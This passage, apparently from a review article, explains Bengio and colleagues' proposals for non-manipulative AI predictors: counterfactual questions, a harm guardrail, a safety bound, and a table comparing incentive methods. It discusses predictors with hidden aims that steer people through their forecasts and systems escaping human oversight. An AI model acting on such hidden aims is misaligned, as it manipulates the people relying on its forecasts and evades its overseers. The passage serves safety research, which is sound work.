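Training pushes the predictor towards a single set of probabilities, those that follow from its starting assumptions and the fixed data. Developers may add later events to the data for a new predictor, but they must not choose between versions by the accuracy of their published forecasts. Companies that train forecasting models on settled events already use fixed data, but they break this rule if they keep whichever model has the best record on live forecasts.

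Bengio and colleagues also treat a published forecast as an intervention, meaning an outside action that changes the future but is not evidence about the past. Someone can then ask for the chance that a product will meet its sales target if the firm announces a forecast of 60%. In the product example, the answer is 60%, and it rises to 80% if the firm announces 100%. Because the question fixes the announcement, the predictor can describe the effect of a forecast without making that forecast.

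Ordinary software around the predictor then searches for an announcement that would come true. If there are several, it might use the auditable rules mentioned earlier to pick the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. In the bank run example, that would be 10% rather than 60% or 90%. If no announcement would come true, the software can pick the one with the smallest error, but this can be a poor choice. In the earlier Covid example, where officials act only on forecasts above 50%, the smallest error comes from announcing 50%, even though a surge would then be certain. It would be more useful to tell the officials what happens if they act and if they don't.

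### Asking about an unread answer

A counterfactual oracle learns from cases in which its answer was actually erased before anyone read it. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest instead asking the predictor what would happen if its answer were deleted immediately or had no influence for some other reason. This doesn't require erasing answers, choosing at random which ones to erase, or waiting for a score.

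This works only if the predictor assigns the imagined situation a nonzero probability. A conditional probability is the chance that the outcome and the condition both happen, divided by the chance of the condition. If the condition is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and training can't favour any answer over another. Bengio and colleagues worry that a system with hidden aims could use this freedom to choose an answer that influences people. They propose rejecting questions whose assumptions are impossible or extremely unlikely.

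Treating the deletion as an intervention also avoids the earlier problem of a predictor taking an ignored answer as a sign of tampering. If the question stipulates the deletion as an outside action, the predictor shouldn't infer anything about why it happened.

The predictor still has to learn what it means to ask about a world where nobody read the forecast. The 2026 paper suggests creating small, harmless situations in which forecasts affect outcomes, and including the results in the training data. Without real erasures, developers cannot directly check the predictor's answers to these questions. Occasional random erasures could therefore still be useful as tests, even if they play no part in training.

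### What the safety bound proves

Training that doesn't reward manipulation could still produce a manipulative predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues offer a bound on how likely this is. The designers specify a harm, such as the system escaping human oversight. A separate check, called a guardrail, uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing each forecast, rather than withholding it, would raise the risk of that harm. The guardrail blocks forecasts that would raise the risk too much. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it would raise the overall risk beyond a set limit despite this check.

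The bound groups possible predictors by how far they are from the training target. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let *C* be the most that training can multiply this share within a group. Then, at every stage of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof is simple once we accept that *C* is limited, so the argument depends on whether *R* and *C* are both small.

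Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small using the example of a guardrail for a mental health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require the guardrail to miss 100 dangerous messages to each of them. If each miss had a 1% chance and the misses were independent, the probability of missing all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They use this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a single flaw could cause every miss. If 1% of predictors failed to detect one style of manipulation, and the chatbot always used that style, the probability of missing all 10,000 would be 1%.

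They expect *C* to be small because training doesn't reward harmful consequences. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident, if whatever makes them dangerous also helps them fit the data. Neither *C* nor *R* can be calculated directly yet. Researchers could disprove a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar training losses, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim.

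The bound doesn't cover deliberate misuse, interactions between several predictors, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Danger is measured using the probabilities the data support, so the bound doesn't protect against hazards that the data don't reveal. It also relies on the assumption that forecasts that individually pass the guardrail don't add up to an unacceptable risk.

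### Objections to a predictor without goals

A capable system trained to be accurate might still learn to make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues reply that training wouldn't reward this, because the training data are already fixed. They also give a formal test of neutrality, in which training must treat two futures alike if they are mirror images and equally likely at the start. Suppose a number starts at zero and wanders, and a forecast can nudge it up or down. A predictor that passes the test can't steer the number towards +10 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally towards −10. But it could still hold the number near zero, which is its own mirror image, so passing the test doesn't rule out every kind of steering.

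In the comments on *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, an online post about the zero-sum project, Hudson doubts that training only on data that forecasts can't affect will produce the right incentives once forecasts can affect outcomes. Bengio and colleagues' reply relies on the bound and on training the predictor to answer questions about interventions. The 2025 paper adds that theories with hidden agendas take longer to describe, and the predictor initially gives shorter theories higher probability. Ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less likely at the start. However, this argument applies to the ideal probabilities, which a real network only approximates.

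A predictor might also contain information that its answers don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues propose having it write out the assumptions behind a forecast in ordinary language, with a probability for each, so that people can check them for consistency. They acknowledge that this is only a partial solution, because a network may contain knowledge that it can't express in words.

Others may object that a system without goals would be less useful than one that can search, run experiments and use tools. Bengio and colleagues would leave those tasks to the surrounding software or to people, and use the predictor to check for risks. But their safety argument doesn't cover the resulting agent. It also doesn't cover a predictor built from an existing language model, because they want to train theirs from scratch. They have not yet tested the design in experiments.

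### How the methods compare

The table includes the two forms of random scoring discussed earlier.

| Method | Needs randomness? | Needs a stated utility? | Predictors | What they report honestly | Main assumption | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | Yes, to decide which answers to hide | No | One | What happens if nobody reads the answer | The answer can't affect the lottery, the hidden outcome or its record | Proof, and a company simulation that didn't test manipulation |
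| Random decisions with weighted scores | Yes, and every action needs some chance | No | One or more | The outcomes of every action | The decision maker uses the stated probabilities | Proofs, simulated learners and a replication market, but no controlled test with people |
| Zero-sum scoring | Only for honest forecasts about actions besides the preferred one | No, but the decision maker must be able to rank forecasts | Two or more | The outcomes of the chosen action, and of any others with some chance | Predictors share information and don't lie together | Proofs and a small simulation |
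| Payment by results | No | Yes, at least for the outcome that occurs | One or more | The best action and its expected utility | The payment reflects what the decision maker really values | Proofs |
| Training that ignores consequences | No | Not for training, but the guardrail needs a definition of harm | One | The outcomes of actions and announcements, as far as the data allow | Training approaches the ideal probabilities and rarely produces dangerous predictors | A proof that depends on untested assumptions |
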